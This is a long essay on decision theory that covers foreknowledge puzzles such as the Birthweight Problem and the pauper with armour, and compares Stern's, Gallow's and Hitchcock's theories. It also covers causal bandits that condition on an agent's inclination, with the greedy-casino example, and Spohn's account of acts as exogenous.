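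Suppose 10% of babies have the gene, and a baby is underweight if and only if the mother smokes or the baby has the gene. The risk of death is 35% with both smoking and the gene, 30% with the gene alone, 5% with smoking alone and 1% with neither. Low weight is a symptom and does no harm itself.

Without the oracle's news, smoking roughly doubles the risk, from 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039 to 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.08.

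When the news is added to the intervened model, the risk depends on her choice. If she intervenes to smoke, low weight was certain anyway, so the news is no evidence about the gene and the risk is still 0.08. If she intervenes to abstain, the gene must have caused the low weight, and the risk is 0.30. Conditioning on the intervention and the news therefore favours smoking, which seems to protect the baby. Causal reasoning favours abstaining, because smoking is worse both for babies with the gene and for babies without it. This conflict arises even if she is certain that her choice is an intervention.

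Stern borrows a simpler case from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, breaking down the door if necessary. An infallible crystal ball shows your front door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. If you do, your chance of being burgled is 1 in 1,000. If you don't, the burglar will almost certainly be the one who breaks it down. Kicking down the door is therefore strong evidence that you won't be burgled, but it has no influence on which house the burglar picks.

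### Where the news enters the calculation

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow compares three theories by the order in which they use the news and the act. Let F be the news and k the background facts that the act does not influence, such as whether the baby has the gene.

- Orthodox causal decision theory, which Gallow defends, adds the news to the actual model and then intervenes on the act. In simple cases, the agent maximises Σ P(k | F) Σ P(s | do(a), k) · u(a, s).
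- Hitchcock's theory intervenes on the act and then adds the news to the intervened model. The agent maximises Σ P(s | do(a), F) · u(a, s).
- Stern's theory intervenes on both the act and the news. The agent maximises Σ P(s | do(a), do(F)) · u(a, s).

The orthodox calculation requires a forecast of the woman's own choice. Suppose she initially thought she was as likely to smoke as to abstain. The probability of an underweight baby was then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The news raises the probability of the gene from 0.1 to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. This probability is the same whichever act she considers.

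| Risk of death | If she smokes | If she abstains | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| News first, then the act (orthodox) | 10.5% | 6.3% | Abstain |
| Act first, then the news (Hitchcock) | 8% | 30% | Smoke |
| Intervene on both (Stern) | 8% | 3.9% | Abstain |

On the orthodox reading, the baby might not be underweight if she abstained, because the oracle described the actual baby, whose low weight may be due to the smoking she will actually do. On Hitchcock's reading, the baby is underweight whatever she does, and her choice is evidence about why. Gallow proves that the three calculations agree whenever the agent has no foreknowledge, so we cannot use ordinary choices to determine which order is right.

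Gallow's objection to Hitchcock's order involves two Christmas presents. Yours contains either a popular toy or a lump of coal, and your sister's contains the other. An oracle tells you that whichever present you put a decorative sticker on contains the toy. Under Hitchcock's theory, you should put the sticker on your own present, because you are then certain to have the toy. But Santa has already packed the presents. If your sister faced the same choice and paid $90 to put the sticker on hers, an onlooker who could see inside the presents would think she was wasting her money, whichever one held the toy.

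Price would respond by changing the account of causation. He proposes that an event depends causally on an act if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would treat the act as evidence for the event. By this definition, the sticker influences what Santa packed, and the choice in Newcomb's problem influences the earlier prediction. The proposal removes the conflict between causal and evidential decision theory, but it implies that people can influence the past, which few causal decision theorists would accept.

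### Black lungs

Stern agrees with Hitchcock about a case called Future Medical Results 1. Smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

smoking → black lungs → cancer

An agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. An oracle tells the agent that a future medical test will show that their lungs have blackened. In the intervened model, the lungs are then black whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking adds no risk of cancer. Stern thinks the agent should smoke.

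Hitchcock stresses that this works only if the news applies to the intervened model. In the actual model, the news would mean that the agent's lungs will blacken if it makes no decision and acts by default, so intervening to abstain could still keep them clean. According to Stern, an interventionist has a principled reason to use the intervened model, because agents intervene when they choose.

Gallow objects that the agent knows its lungs will blacken but doesn't know that they will blacken whatever it does. Suppose almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. If the agent smokes, the oracle was right, but the agent has probably killed itself when it could have lived. If the agent finds itself abstaining, it has evidence that the oracle was wrong. Gallow compares the agent to someone who knows he will stay in bed and miss a meeting. That person can't use this knowledge to justify staying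 in bed, because he would not have had it if he had got up.

Gallow is right about this version of the case. Stern doesn't say in his description what else blackens lungs, and his verdict is much more plausible if something unrelated to smoking will blacken the agent's lungs.

In Future Medical Results 2, Stern adds a gene that blackens the lungs but also gives some protection against cancer. Black lungs are now a collider, a common effect of smoking and the gene. Once the agent knows that its lungs will blacken, abstaining is evidence that it has the gene, so Hitchcock's theory gives it a cancer-related reason to abstain. Stern considers this a mistake by causal standards, because smoking has no more influence on cancer than before. In Gallow's version of the case, where the gene is rare, orthodox causal decision theory recommends against whatever the agent expects to do. If the agent expects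 to smoke, smoking is probably what will blacken its lungs, but if it expects to abstain, the protective gene probably will, and smoking would do little harm.

### The pauper and the crystal ball

Lewis's pauper will go into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. Before he decides, an oracle tells him he will survive.

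In Gallow's version, surviving is worth 10 to the pauper, and keeping his savings is worth 1 more whether he lives or dies. If he uses only the chances, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he instead treats his survival as certain under both options, as he would under Hitchcock's or Stern's theory, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11. Stern interprets Lewis's theory as also treating survival as settled.

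Gallow's own version of causal decision theory gives an intermediate answer. It includes a principle called strong centering: if an agent in fact performs an act, then what would happen if it performed that act is exactly what does happen. So if the pauper is going to buy armour, buying it leads to survival, but going without would have meant a 90% chance of death. If he is not going to buy it, he survives without it. Let c be his credence that he will buy. The values are then:

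Buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

Not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above one fifth and worse if it is below. The theory therefore recommends whatever the pauper is fairly confident he will do. Gallow dislikes this, but points out that causal decision theory has the same problem without oracles, for instance when a fairy godmother leaves cake in whichever city she predicts you will visit. He also thinks the theory is right about each act's value, since a pauper who buys armour has probably saved his life, and one who survives without it has saved his money.

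Foreknowledge also raises a problem for Lewis's view of chance. Lewis thought that a person's credence should normally match the known chance, but not if a crystal ball provides direct evidence about the outcome. Price imagines a coin with a 50% chance of heads. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. A reliable informant with a crystal ball reports that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when you bet. The expected payoff based on the chances is $50 for heads and $25 for tails, but the informant's report changes these to $1 and $49.50.

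If you must bet, Lewis's view of evidence favours tails. But if you may also decline, the crystal ball's evidence is conditional on your betting. Lewis's formula ignores evidence that is conditional on acts, so it seems to leave only the chances, which favour heads. Price finds it implausible that the right bet should depend on whether you were free to decline a bet that costs nothing.

Gallow answers a similar case by distinguishing the chance of an outcome from what would have happened. Suppose a crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. If betting does not affect the coin, it would land tails whether or not the agent bet. This answer is enough when the news is unconditional. If the news is instead a correlation between bets and results, the problem is the same as Newcomb's.

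### Intervening on the news

Stern's rule for updating on foreknowledge builds on the usual interventionist method. The agent first models each option as an intervention on the act. It then replaces the news with an intervention that makes the news true, which removes all arrows into the variable the news is about. Finally, it calculates expected utility with the evidential formula, conditioning on both interventions.

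In the Birthweight Problem, removing the arrows into low weight leaves it with no cause in the graph. Abstaining is then no longer evidence of the gene, whose probability stays at 0.1. In the burglary case, something unrelated to your foot or the burglar brings down the door, so the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000 whatever you do. The method never creates a spurious correlation between the act and something the act does not influence, because the intervention that makes the news true is not an effect of the act.

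An agent might have only vague evidence, learning that its lungs will blacken but not how badly. Stern then uses a weaker outside cause that rules out clean lungs but doesn't determine how black they become. Several probability distributions fit this description, and choosing among them requires a further principle.

The rule seems to violate a basic norm of Bayesian reasoning, that people should update on exactly what they learn. The woman learned that her baby will be underweight, not that something unconnected with her smoking and the gene will make it underweight.

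Stern defends the rule with a conception of choice from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that, for the person choosing, a present act of will is irrelevant to any past event. Stern extends the idea to everything the agent regards as settled, which for the woman includes her baby's weight. A genuine choice must then be causally autonomous, meaning that nothing in the model causes it, and evidentially autonomous, meaning that it is not evidence about anything the agent already has evidence about. For ordinary choices, causal autonomy guarantees evidential autonomy. An agent with foreknowledge must secure evidential autonomy separately by intervening on the news.

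The woman can still believe that her own smoking may turn out to be the reason for the low weight. When she deliberates, however, she sets aside the possibilities in which it is, because her choice would not be genuine in those cases by Ramsey's standard. Stern thus frees her act from its usual causes and also frees the baby's weight from the influence of her act.

Stern's method is also useful when no oracle is involved. Suppose a medical test shows that an agent's lungs are already black, and the agent knows that black lungs stay black. A journal article provides a causal model that includes smoking, the gene and the future state of the lungs, but not their present state. The agent can only enter the test result as "the lungs will be black", which is an effect of smoking in the model. Conditioning on it would create a false reason to abstain. Intervening on it is correct, because the agent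 knows that future smoking did not blacken the lungs.

The rule works less well when the news may be true because of the choice itself. Gallow imagines a choice between a guaranteed $1 and a guaranteed $100. An oracle announces that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you intervene to make the news true, you end up $100 richer even if you take the $1, so Stern's rule permits taking the $1. Stern replies that someone who is certain that their own choice will make the prophecy true isn't making a genuine choice, so his theory makes no recommendation. But a person who can take either $1 or $100 does seem to have an easy decision to make.

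Intervening on the news can also discard useful information, a possibility Stern raises himself. In Birthweight, suppose smoking lowered the risk of death from 30% to 10% for babies with the gene but raised it from 1% to 5% for the others. Smoking would then be better if the probability of the gene were above one sixth, or about 0.17. For a woman who was equally likely to smoke or abstain, the news that the baby will be underweight raises that probability to 0.18, but Stern's rule leaves it at 0.1 and recommends abstaining. The rule breaks the link between the gene and low weight, which removes the spurious correlation but also removes real evidence about what smoking would do.

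### Correlated beliefs about unconnected events

*The Chances of Choices* also examines a gap in Glymour and Meek's proposal that doesn't involve foreknowledge. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective chances but not for a rational person's credences. Schwarz illustrated the problem with his two hypotheses about smoking and cancer. Stern shows that the problem arises even when no one is making a choice.

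Two meteorologists forecast the weather in New Orleans and the air quality in Shanghai. The pessimist puts the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and the optimist puts them at 0.4 each. Both treat the two events as independent. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. This makes the pessimist twice as likely as the optimist to be right, so your credence in bad air should rise to ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.4, or about 0.67. The rain is evidence about the air in Shanghai even though you know the two are causally unconnected.

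Stern answers the suspicion of a hidden common cause by arguing that the same reasoning works for events as remote from each other as rain in New Orleans and a European victory in the next World Cup. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu suggest that a person in this position could keep both forecasts as a set instead of averaging them, so that each forecast satisfies the Markov condition. Stern accepts that this is sometimes reasonable, but not that it is required. For example, if you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, you may surely average the two chances and assign a probability of 0.75 to heads.

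### Equal chances for every option

To repair the proposal, Stern constrains the chances of the choices themselves. Averaging several hypotheses creates a correlation between an act and a state only if the hypotheses disagree about the chance of the act. If they all give the act the same chance c, performing it cannot favour one hypothesis over another. Let αᵢ be the agent's credence in hypothesis i, and Pᵢ(s) the chance of state s under that hypothesis. The act and the state are independent under each hypothesis, so the agent's credence in the act given the state is

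Σ αᵢ · c · Pᵢ(s) / Σ αᵢ · Pᵢ(s) = c.

This is the same as the agent's credence in the act before learning the state, so the two are independent in its credences too.

Suppose the chance of smoking were 0.5 under both hypotheses in Schwarz's example, instead of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Deciding to smoke would then leave the hypotheses equally probable, and the probability of cancer would be 0.5 whatever the agent decided. Smoking would be worth −40 and abstaining −50, so the evidential formula would recommend smoking.

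Stern considers two constraints that would make the hypotheses agree. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option, whatever those chances are. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance, which is 0.5 when there are two. Stern thinks Chance Indifference fits a common intuition that a real choice is up to the agent, with nothing pushing the agent one way beforehand.

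Chance Transparency is enough for ordinary choices but does not help with foreknowledge. Even if the woman in the Birthweight Problem were certain of all the relevant chances, abstaining would still be evidence of the gene. Chance Indifference does help, because Stern's chances depend on the agent's evidence. If smoking and abstaining each start with a chance of 0.5, the news that her baby will be underweight raises the chance of smoking to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The options no longer have equal chances, so if the low weight may be an effect of her choice, the choice is not genuine. She should therefore consider only the possibilities in which something else causes the low weight, and in those she should abstain. Chance Indifference explains why a genuine choice must be evidentially autonomous, which Stern had previously only assumed.

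The drawback is a very narrow idea of choice. In most decisions, people's habits, character and preferences make some options much more likely than others. Nearly everyone offered either $1 or $100 will take the $100. Stern could say that such a preference is part of the agent rather than an outside influence. But he treats chances as relative to the agent's evidence, and people usually know that they prefer $100 to $1. If this knowledge counts as evidence, the easiest decisions are not genuine choices on his account.

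The constraint also achieves less than it first appears to, because Stern's earlier interventionist decision theory already recommends smoking in Schwarz's example without any assumption about the chances of choices. Chance Indifference adds a way to reach causal verdicts with the evidential formula, and so to keep Glymour and Meek's view that the two camps disagree only about the nature of choice.

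Gallow thinks foreknowledge refutes that view. Even if everyone agreed that the person with the sticker was intervening, evidential decision theorists would put the sticker on their own present, and causal decision theorists would see no reason to prefer either present. Stern can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the person has a genuine choice.

Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true. He accepts that philosophers of action may find it naive, and suggests that if it is false, this could be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach. That argument would threaten causal theorists who rely on the evidential formula. Those who follow Lewis or Gallow do not need the chances to be equal, because they do not treat an act as evidence about things it cannot influence.

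## Changing the act while keeping what the inclination reveals

An oracle's news is about something the agent's choice will influence, but agents also have evidence about what influences them. A hidden condition may affect both which option appeals to an agent and how well each option turns out. In that case, the agent's inclination, meaning the act it would perform if nothing overruled it, is evidence about the condition. The intervened model removes the arrow from the condition to the act. The freed agent still has an inclination, but the usual calculation doesn't use it and averages over all agents.

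### The expected result for agents with a given inclination

Let X be the act that an agent is inclined to perform, and let Yₓ be the outcome it would get if something made it do x. The expected result of doing x for agents inclined to do x′ is then

E(Yₓ | X = x′).

In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) define the corresponding probabilities using people who choose for themselves. They take everyone who in fact does x′ and ask what would have happened if an intervention had made them do x.

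In the numerical version of the lesion story, the probabilities of cancer are:

| | Inclined to smoke | Inclined to abstain | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made to smoke | 27.5% | 7.6% | 14% |
| Made to abstain | 27.5% | 7.6% | 14% |

Conditioning on the act compares the 27.5% for people who are inclined to smoke and do with the 7.6% for people who are inclined to abstain and do. Intervening on everybody compares the two figures in the last column. Changing the act while keeping the inclination fixed compares the two figures within the column for that inclination. An agent inclined to smoke has a worse outlook than the average person, but abstaining would not improve it. Smoking is better by 10 in both groups.

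In the lesion story, the inclination changes the forecast but not the advice. The same is true in Park and Lee's example of a clinic, where the inclination is the physician's. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everyone else. Suppose A cures the youngest 40% of patients and B only the youngest 20%. In the clinic's records, B cures a quarter of those who get it and A cures nobody, because all the patients on A are old. In a randomised trial, A would cure 40% and B 20%. Among patients whose physician is inclined to prescribe B, A would cure 50% and B cures 25%. Among the rest, neither treatment works. A does at least as well as B in both groups, so a policymaker who knows the trial result can ignore what physicians are inclined to do.

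### The greedy casino

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) invented a case in which the inclination does change the advice. A casino finds that it can predict which slot machine a gambler will play from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The gamblers do not realise that these factors influence them. The casino installs machines that detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts to exploit the gamblers' habits.

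*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a later version of the story that is the easiest to follow. Machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. A gambler arrives at one of them and either stays or switches to its neighbour. Sober gamblers prefer the quiet machine and drunk ones prefer the blinking machine. Half the gamblers are drunk, and half of each group arrives at a blinking machine, so the four situations below are equally common. The last two columns give the chance of winning.

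| Gambler and first machine | Inclination | Wins by staying | Wins by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, quiet | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Switch | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, quiet | Switch | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

An observer on the casino floor sees only gamblers who follow their inclinations. Those who stay win 10% of the time if sober and 20% if drunk, an average of 15%. Those who switch also win 15% of the time.

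The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so state inspectors run a randomised trial in which they pay gamblers to play a machine picked at random. In the trial, staying wins (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30% of the time, and switching wins (50 + 10 + 20 + 40)/4 = 30%. The casino passes the inspection, even though its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

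Neither the floor data nor the trial gives a gambler any reason to prefer one machine. Grouping gamblers by inclination does:

| | Wins by staying | Wins by switching |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to stay | 15% | 45% |
| Inclined to switch | 45% | 15% |

Gamblers who switch when they are inclined to stay win 45% of the time, the average of 50% for sober gamblers at quiet machines and 40% for drunk gamblers at blinking ones. A gambler should therefore do the opposite of what he is inclined to do, which triples his chance of winning. He does not need to know that he is drunk or that the lights affect him. Knowing this would not improve his chances in this example, because the machine he is not inclined to play is the better one in all four situations.

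Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's rule for such cases is to choose the act a that maximises E(Yₐ | X = x′), where x′ is the agent's inclination. Ordinary causal decision theory, applied to the whole population, maximises E(Yₐ) and ranks the machines equally.

### Combining the floor data with the trial

Although each set of data is uninformative alone, the two together imply the 45% figure. The trial's result for switching is an average over gamblers inclined to stay and gamblers inclined to switch, who are equally numerous. By consistency, the second group wins 15% of the time by switching, as on the casino floor. If z is the unknown figure for the first group, then

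0.30 = 0.5 × z + 0.5 × 0.15,

so z = 0.45. Mueller and Pearl combined trial data with data on free choices in a similar way to find out whom a drug would save.

This shortcut works because there are only two options. With three machines, the trial provides one equation for each machine, but each equation has two unknowns, one for each group of gamblers inclined to play something else. Causal assumptions can sometimes supply the missing information. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a procedure that takes a causal graph and determines whether experiments can reveal the probability of a given counterfactual, but a gambler who knows nothing about how the casino works has no such graph.

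### Interrupting the agent before it acts

Researchers long assumed that nobody could measure these results directly. A gambler who stays reveals an inclination to stay, but not what switching would have paid. In an ordinary trial, a coin toss replaces the gambler's choice before anyone learns what the gambler would have chosen.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's solution is to let the agent make up its mind and then interrupt it. The experimenter stops a gambler who is about to pull a lever, records which machine he was about to play, and then picks a machine at random for him. After many rounds, the experimenter sorts the results by inclination and by machine played, and averages the results in each of the four categories. In Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's version, the random phase lasts a set number of rounds, after which each agent performs whichever act has done best for agents with the same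 inclination.

The procedure avoids Dawid's objection that no data can show how one person's outcomes under two options correlate. The casino averages do not depend on that correlation, because no gambler has to play the same round on both machines. Park and Lee stress that a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition and still be impossible to observe in an experiment. One example is the share of gamblers who would win by switching and lose by staying.

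### Simulated gamblers

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea on a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts and sees only the result of its choice. A standard method is Thompson sampling, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's payout, draws a value from each, and picks the option with the highest draw. The learner therefore chooses options that have done well more often, but still tries uncertain ones.

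They compared three versions. One ignored the inclination, and another kept separate records for each inclination. The third, causal Thompson sampling, also used the floor data as its initial estimate of what following the inclination pays, and gave extra weight to the machine that looked better. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each. They measured regret, the expected winnings that a learner gives up compared with a player who can see both the lights and the gambler's condition.

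| | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, ignoring inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling, separate records by inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure follows from the payoff table. A learner who cannot distinguish the machines wins 30% of the time when 45% is possible, so it should lose 0.15 per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds. Playing longer would not help, since its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

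In the second casino, the floor data favor the first machine, but the trial favors the second. Gamblers who choose the first machine win 40% of the time, and those who choose the second win 15%. Under random assignment, gamblers win 35% of the time on the first machine and 37.5% on the second. But gamblers inclined to play the first machine would win 60% of the time on the second, and those inclined to play the second would win 30% on the first. The best rule is again to do the opposite of one's inclination, which wins 45% of the time.

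One reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, objected that once a learner can observe the intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a familiar problem in which the learner sees relevant information before each choice. The reviewer also asked why only the causal version used the floor data. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that existing methods could solve the problem by treating the intention as context. But they argued that bandit researchers had not distinguished the intended act from the executed one, and that this distinction shows how to use the floor data correctly.

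The results support both sides. An ordinary contextual method that records the inclination achieves most of the improvement, from 150 to 11. The floor data and the extra weighting reduce the figure further, to about 1. But a researcher who did not separate the intended act from the executed one would have no reason to record the inclination.

### When the inclination is worth recording

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that responds to inclinations is never worse than the best policy that ignores them, because a policy that is allowed to respond to inclinations can also prescribe the same act for every inclination. The two best policies are equally good if no hidden condition influences both the inclination and the outcome. They can also be equally good when such a condition exists, as in the lesion and clinic examples, provided that the same act is best for every group.

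The theorem concerns policies that the agent has already found. Finding one takes longer when the agent has to sort its data by inclination. With ten options, it must estimate a hundred averages instead of ten. If the inclination turns out to be irrelevant, the extra effort doesn't improve the policy, a concern that another reviewer raised.

The benefit also depends on whose inclination it is. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, and so the causes of what it does. Those causes are therefore unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program, whereas the drunk gambler can't see what causes his own choices.

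Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's own examples of artificial systems mostly involve a human's inclination. In one, a program controls a shop's stock and can see what the manager intends to order. The manager's intention depends on conditions that the program cannot observe. Following the intention earns an expected reward of 0.1 per period, and doing the reverse earns 0.9. A program that replaced the manager would lose the information that the intention gives about those conditions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and propose limiting how often a system may consult the human. A self-driving car, for instance, might ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the journey.

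### One diagram for the inclination and the imposed act

The lesion graph has a single variable for smoking. It can represent the act that the agent is inclined to perform or the act that an intervention imposes, but not both. A graph of the interrupted gambler needs a variable for each:

inclination ← hidden conditions → payout ← imposed act

The hidden conditions are the gambler's sobriety and the lights. The inclination doesn't affect the payout here, but it is evidence about the hidden conditions, which do affect it. A coin determines the imposed act. If the agent instead follows a rule such as "do the opposite", the graph gains an arrow from the inclination to the imposed act. The act is then correlated with the hidden conditions again, but only through the inclination, so once the inclination is known, the act provides no further evidence about them.

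Twin networks reach the same result by duplicating the model. One copy describes what happens when the agent acts on its inclination, and the other describes what happens when something imposes an act. The copies share their exogenous variables, so the same gambler is equally drunk in both.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the calculation in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. To find what a gambler inclined to stay would win by switching, one first infers the hidden conditions from his inclination. He is equally likely to be sober at a quiet machine or drunk at a blinking one. One then sets the act in the second copy to "switch" and, finally, averages the payouts of 50% and 40% to get 45%. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that such a calculation differs from both simple conditioning and simple intervention. The inclination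 changes the probabilities of the hidden conditions, but the imposed act does not.

Single-world intervention graphs, which Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced, split the act into two halves. One keeps the arrows that lead into the act and represents what the agent would have done without the intervention. The other has the imposed value and keeps the arrows that lead out. Each later variable represents what would happen under that value, so the graph is more compact than a twin network, with one payout instead of two.

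The inclination could be informative about the payout if the causal graph has a path between them. In the casino, such a path runs through the hidden conditions. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) treats these graphs as a useful tool for finding such dependencies, but not as a foundation for a theory of counterfactuals.

Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, illustrates a related graph with a car. A driver turns the wheel left or right, and a computer in the wheel senses the choice and determines which way the car goes. The computer's records can be used to learn how each direction works out for each inclination if the computer senses the driver's decision accurately and road conditions do not change while the computer intervenes.

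Sequences of acts are harder to analyze. Suppose the computer controls both the turn signal and the wheel. If it changes the signal, the driver's next inclination responds to the changed signal, so the computer cannot observe what the driver would have done with the wheel if it had left the signal alone. Skalnes shows how to estimate the results of policies that respond to each inclination as it arises, but leaves open how to recover the results for drivers grouped by what they would have done without interference.

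### When nobody may overrule the agent

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical in medicine. An algorithm can recommend a treatment, but about half of people with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medicines.

They propose learning from whether patients follow the recommendation, but this can mislead an algorithm that credits each result to the treatment the patient actually took. Suppose that rich patients are healthy and always take a certain treatment, while poor patients are less healthy and take it only when a doctor prescribes it. The treatment lowers everybody's wellbeing by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor. If the rich make up more than a quarter of those who take it, the average wellbeing of those treated is above zero.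 Everyone who goes untreated is poor and has a wellbeing of zero, so the algorithm would recommend the harmful treatment.

Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine several ways of crediting results and let the algorithm learn which works best. In simulations based on data from a large stroke trial, their two methods saved 8.9 and 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best method that ignored compliance. Compliance is only a partial substitute for knowing the inclination, because a patient who takes a prescribed treatment might have taken it anyway, and the algorithm receives compliance data only after making its recommendation.

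### Inclinations that respond to the procedure

Even where interruption is possible, the experimenter must step in after the agent has finished deliberating but before it acts, because Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the agent's final decision as the inclination. They observe that an agent may change its mind several times while deliberating.

Their model also assumes that the inclination arises in the same way whether or not anyone will interrupt. This assumption might fail for people who know about the procedure. Suppose a gambler who used to stay learns to do the opposite of what he is inclined to do. After a few nights, switching may become his first impulse. If he reverses that impulse too, he stays and again wins 15% of the time, because the rule works only for the inclination he would have had without it.

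Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty. Suppose the predictor detects inclinations with 99% accuracy, and something may overrule the agent after the predictor has filled the boxes. Agents inclined to take one box would average $990,000 if they did so and $991,000 if made to take both. Agents inclined to take both would average $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each group, as causal decision theorists would expect. But an agent cannot count on the $991,000 by cultivating an inclination to take one box and planning to overrule it, because a good predictor might detect the plan too. These averages no longer apply if the predictor is 99% accurate about what people finally do, including those who overrule themselves.

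The procedure also requires the experimenter to interrupt many gamblers whose inclinations arise in the same way and who face the same mixture of hidden conditions. One of the NIPS reviewers made the related point that using the floor data on other players to advise a new player assumes that all of them would form the same intention in the same circumstances. Someone who faces an unusual choice only once has no such records, so they would need a causal model of how their inclination arose to work out what it reveals.

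## Treating the agent's deliberation as a cause of the act

An agent that treats its inclination as evidence is thinking of its own decision as having causes, much as an onlooker would. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argues that those causes have no place in the model an agent uses to decide. On his account, the freed agent is the actual agent as it appears in its own deliberation, where its options have no causes, so freeing it requires no miracle or outside intervention. An observer's model of the same agent does include the causes of its decision.

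### No probabilities for the agent's own options

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn defends a principle he first proposed in 1976, that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the options under consideration. His main argument is that the model doesn't need them. To decide whether to smoke, an agent needs to know how good smoking and abstaining would each be, and the probability that it will smoke affects neither value. Spohn thinks this is true even of the evidential formula, which uses the probability of each state given the act but not the probability of the act.

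A second principle follows, that acts are exogenous in a decision model. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, derives it from how arrows and probabilities fit together in a causal graph. An arrow from the gene to smoking means that the probability of smoking depends on the gene. In the numerical lesion story, that probability is 0.8 for carriers and 0.2 for non-carriers. A model without probabilities for smoking cannot contain these figures, so it cannot contain the arrow. Instead, it contains one set of probabilities for the rest of the world if the agent smokes and another if the agent abstains.

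The causal Markov condition implies that an exogenous act is independent of everything it does not affect. The gene therefore has probability 0.2 in both sets, and cancer has probability 0.14. The intervened model gives the same figures, but Spohn reaches them without assuming an intervention.

An evidential decision theorist could accept the first principle and still resist this conclusion. Half of smokers carry the gene, and about 6% of abstainers do. These figures also give one set of probabilities for each option without requiring a probability of smoking. If smoking is exogenous, the figures fit a causal graph only when smoking causes the gene. Spohn rules this out because his arrows follow the order of events in time, and the gene comes before smoking. His derivation will therefore persuade people who already think that the probabilities used in choosing must match the causal order,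 which evidential decision theorists deny.

### The agent's model and the observer's

Spohn accepts that, from an observer's perspective, the agent's beliefs and desires cause the act and have causes of their own. He calls the observer's perspective theoretical and descriptive. The agent's perspective is practical and normative, because the agent has to work out what it should do.

Spohn argues that neither the agent's perspective nor the observer's is primary, because nobody can complete the observer's model without also asking how people ought to choose. He therefore rejects the view that the observer's model is the true one and the agent's is the same model with some arrows missing, which would make acts free only in an incomplete picture. Psychologists explain decisions partly by measuring how far people depart from rational choice, so they need a standard of rationality, and which standard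 is correct is a normative question. Spohn extends the point to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows all the physical facts and laws. The demon could not tell from physics alone that somebody was reasoning badly. It would first need to understand what good reasoning is, and Spohn thinks it could do so only by taking up the normative perspective.

This is a good argument that psychology needs norms, but it doesn't settle which model a Newcomb chooser should use. A bystander betting on what is in the opaque box has to use the link between the chooser's earlier state and the choice. The bystander may also need the concept of rationality to understand the chooser, but that doesn't show that the chooser is right to leave the link out.

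### Can people predict what they are choosing?

The usual objection to Spohn's first principle is that people can often predict their own acts, and have more information about themselves than anyone else has. Spohn agrees about later choices. A man who knows that he will brush his teeth tonight is predicting the situation he will be in and what he will think best in it. The principle covers only the options currently at issue. An agent that has found the best of these options can also predict taking it, but this prediction follows from the decision and adds nothing to it, so the model still doesn't have to include it.

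The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stronger thesis under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He held that a rational agent cannot have probabilities for its options while it is deliberating. Hájek reconstructs one of Levi's arguments in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Levi thinks that if a rational agent assigns such probabilities, it must be certain that it will choose rationally, so it rules out every irrational option. But Levi counts an option as available only if the agent has not ruled it out. Every available option would therefore be rational, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude.

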